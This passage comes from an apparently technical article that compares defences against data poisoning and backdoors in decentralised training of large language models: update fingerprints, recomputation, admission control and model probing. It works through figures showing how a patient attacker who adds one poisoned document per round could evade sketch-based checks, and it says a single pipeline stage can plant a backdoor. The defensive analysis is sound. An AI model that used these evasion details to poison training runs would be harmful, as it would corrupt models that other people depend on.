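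These checks would expose noise, reversed gradients and idle participants, but probably not a patient attacker. A participant processes about 11.8 million tokens per round, and a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average length that Souly and colleagues used, is about 1/7,000 of that. Even if its gradient lies ten times as far from the mean as an ordinary document's, it increases the update's squared distance from the mean by only about 1.4%. A sketch of 400 numbers typically misestimates squared distances by about 7%, which is enough to hide that increase. Comparing full updates would hardly help, because honest updates also differ from one another. The loss on ordinary text would barely change either.

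One participant who slipped in one such document per round would deliver 250 documents in 250 rounds, less than 5% of the run. Souly and colleagues tested only conventional training and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so we don't know whether 250 documents would be enough here.

Agora, built by the company Pluralis, relies more on controlling who may join. In its run with 8.6 billion parameters, it split the model into seven stages, and each contributor held only one. According to Avraham and colleagues, a central service called the Authorizer can check that a machine is fast enough, reachable by others and running an unmodified copy of the software. Every participant must also have an identity that the operator can ban. Admitted machines receive signed credentials that expire quickly, and they refuse connections from anyone without them. The operator runs the first and last stages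 itself. To save bandwidth, the system compresses the signals between stages about a hundredfold, and the machines in each stage average 5% of their parameters at a time.

Two earlier runs avoided much of the problem by admitting only approved participants. Lidin and colleagues list Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, 8-bit updates and up to 14 participants at once, and Psyche's Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. Published benchmark scores for such runs are weak evidence that nobody attacked them, since a successful backdoor would leave the scores unchanged.

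When a model is split into stages, a dishonest participant can alter the signals that pass through its stage as well as its updates. SENTINEL, also from Pluralis, compares these signals with their running average, using distances, the share of reversed signs and random projections. In effect, it is a fingerprint defence at a much larger scale than most, with models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 176 workers. In more than 75 attack setups, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that it caught the most damaging attacks more reliably than weaker ones, which it sometimes missed. The attacks they tested were meant to disrupt training, but *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker who controls a single intermediate stage can also plant a backdoor.

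The gap in scale is wider for fingerprints of updates. The largest models in the training tests had 22 million parameters for TinyGuard and 11.2 million for SketchGuard. RandEigen's tests included a model with 410 million parameters, but Covenant-72B is still about 175 times as large as that model.

### Fingerprints compared with other checks

In recomputation, the most direct check, the server repeats a contributor's calculation on the same data and compares the results. This exposes any false update, including one that would pass every statistical test, but repeating every calculation uses half of the available computing power. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random spot checks because some attacks ruin training within a few steps.

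Spot checks are more useful against slow attacks. If the server recomputes 1% of contributions at random, an attacker who cheats in 250 rounds has an 8% chance of never being caught. In a run like Covenant-72B, where participants download assigned data, spot checks would also expose someone who added their own poisoned documents. The server would need to allow for small rounding differences between machines. It can't recompute contributions in federated learning, because the data stay private. Recomputation also can't detect poison that was already in the assigned data.

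| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of updates | Updates far from the others | Small repeated shifts, poison with ordinary gradients | At least one pass over each update |
| Recomputation | Any departure from the assigned calculation | Poison in the assigned data | Up to half of all computing power |
| Admission control | Weak machines, altered software, banned identities | Attackers who meet the entry requirements | A trusted authority |
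| Loss on held-out text | Updates that make the model generally worse | Backdoors | Running the model for each update tested |
| Prompting the model | Backdoors of the kind the prompts look for | Other backdoors | Running the model on many prompts |

Admission control also supports the other checks, because a robust rule works only while attackers remain a minority. If one person can join under many names, nothing limits the fraction of participants who are corrupted. Hardware requirements make this more expensive. Covenant-72B expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 graphics cards, so an attacker would have needed at least 72 cards to take nine of 17 places.
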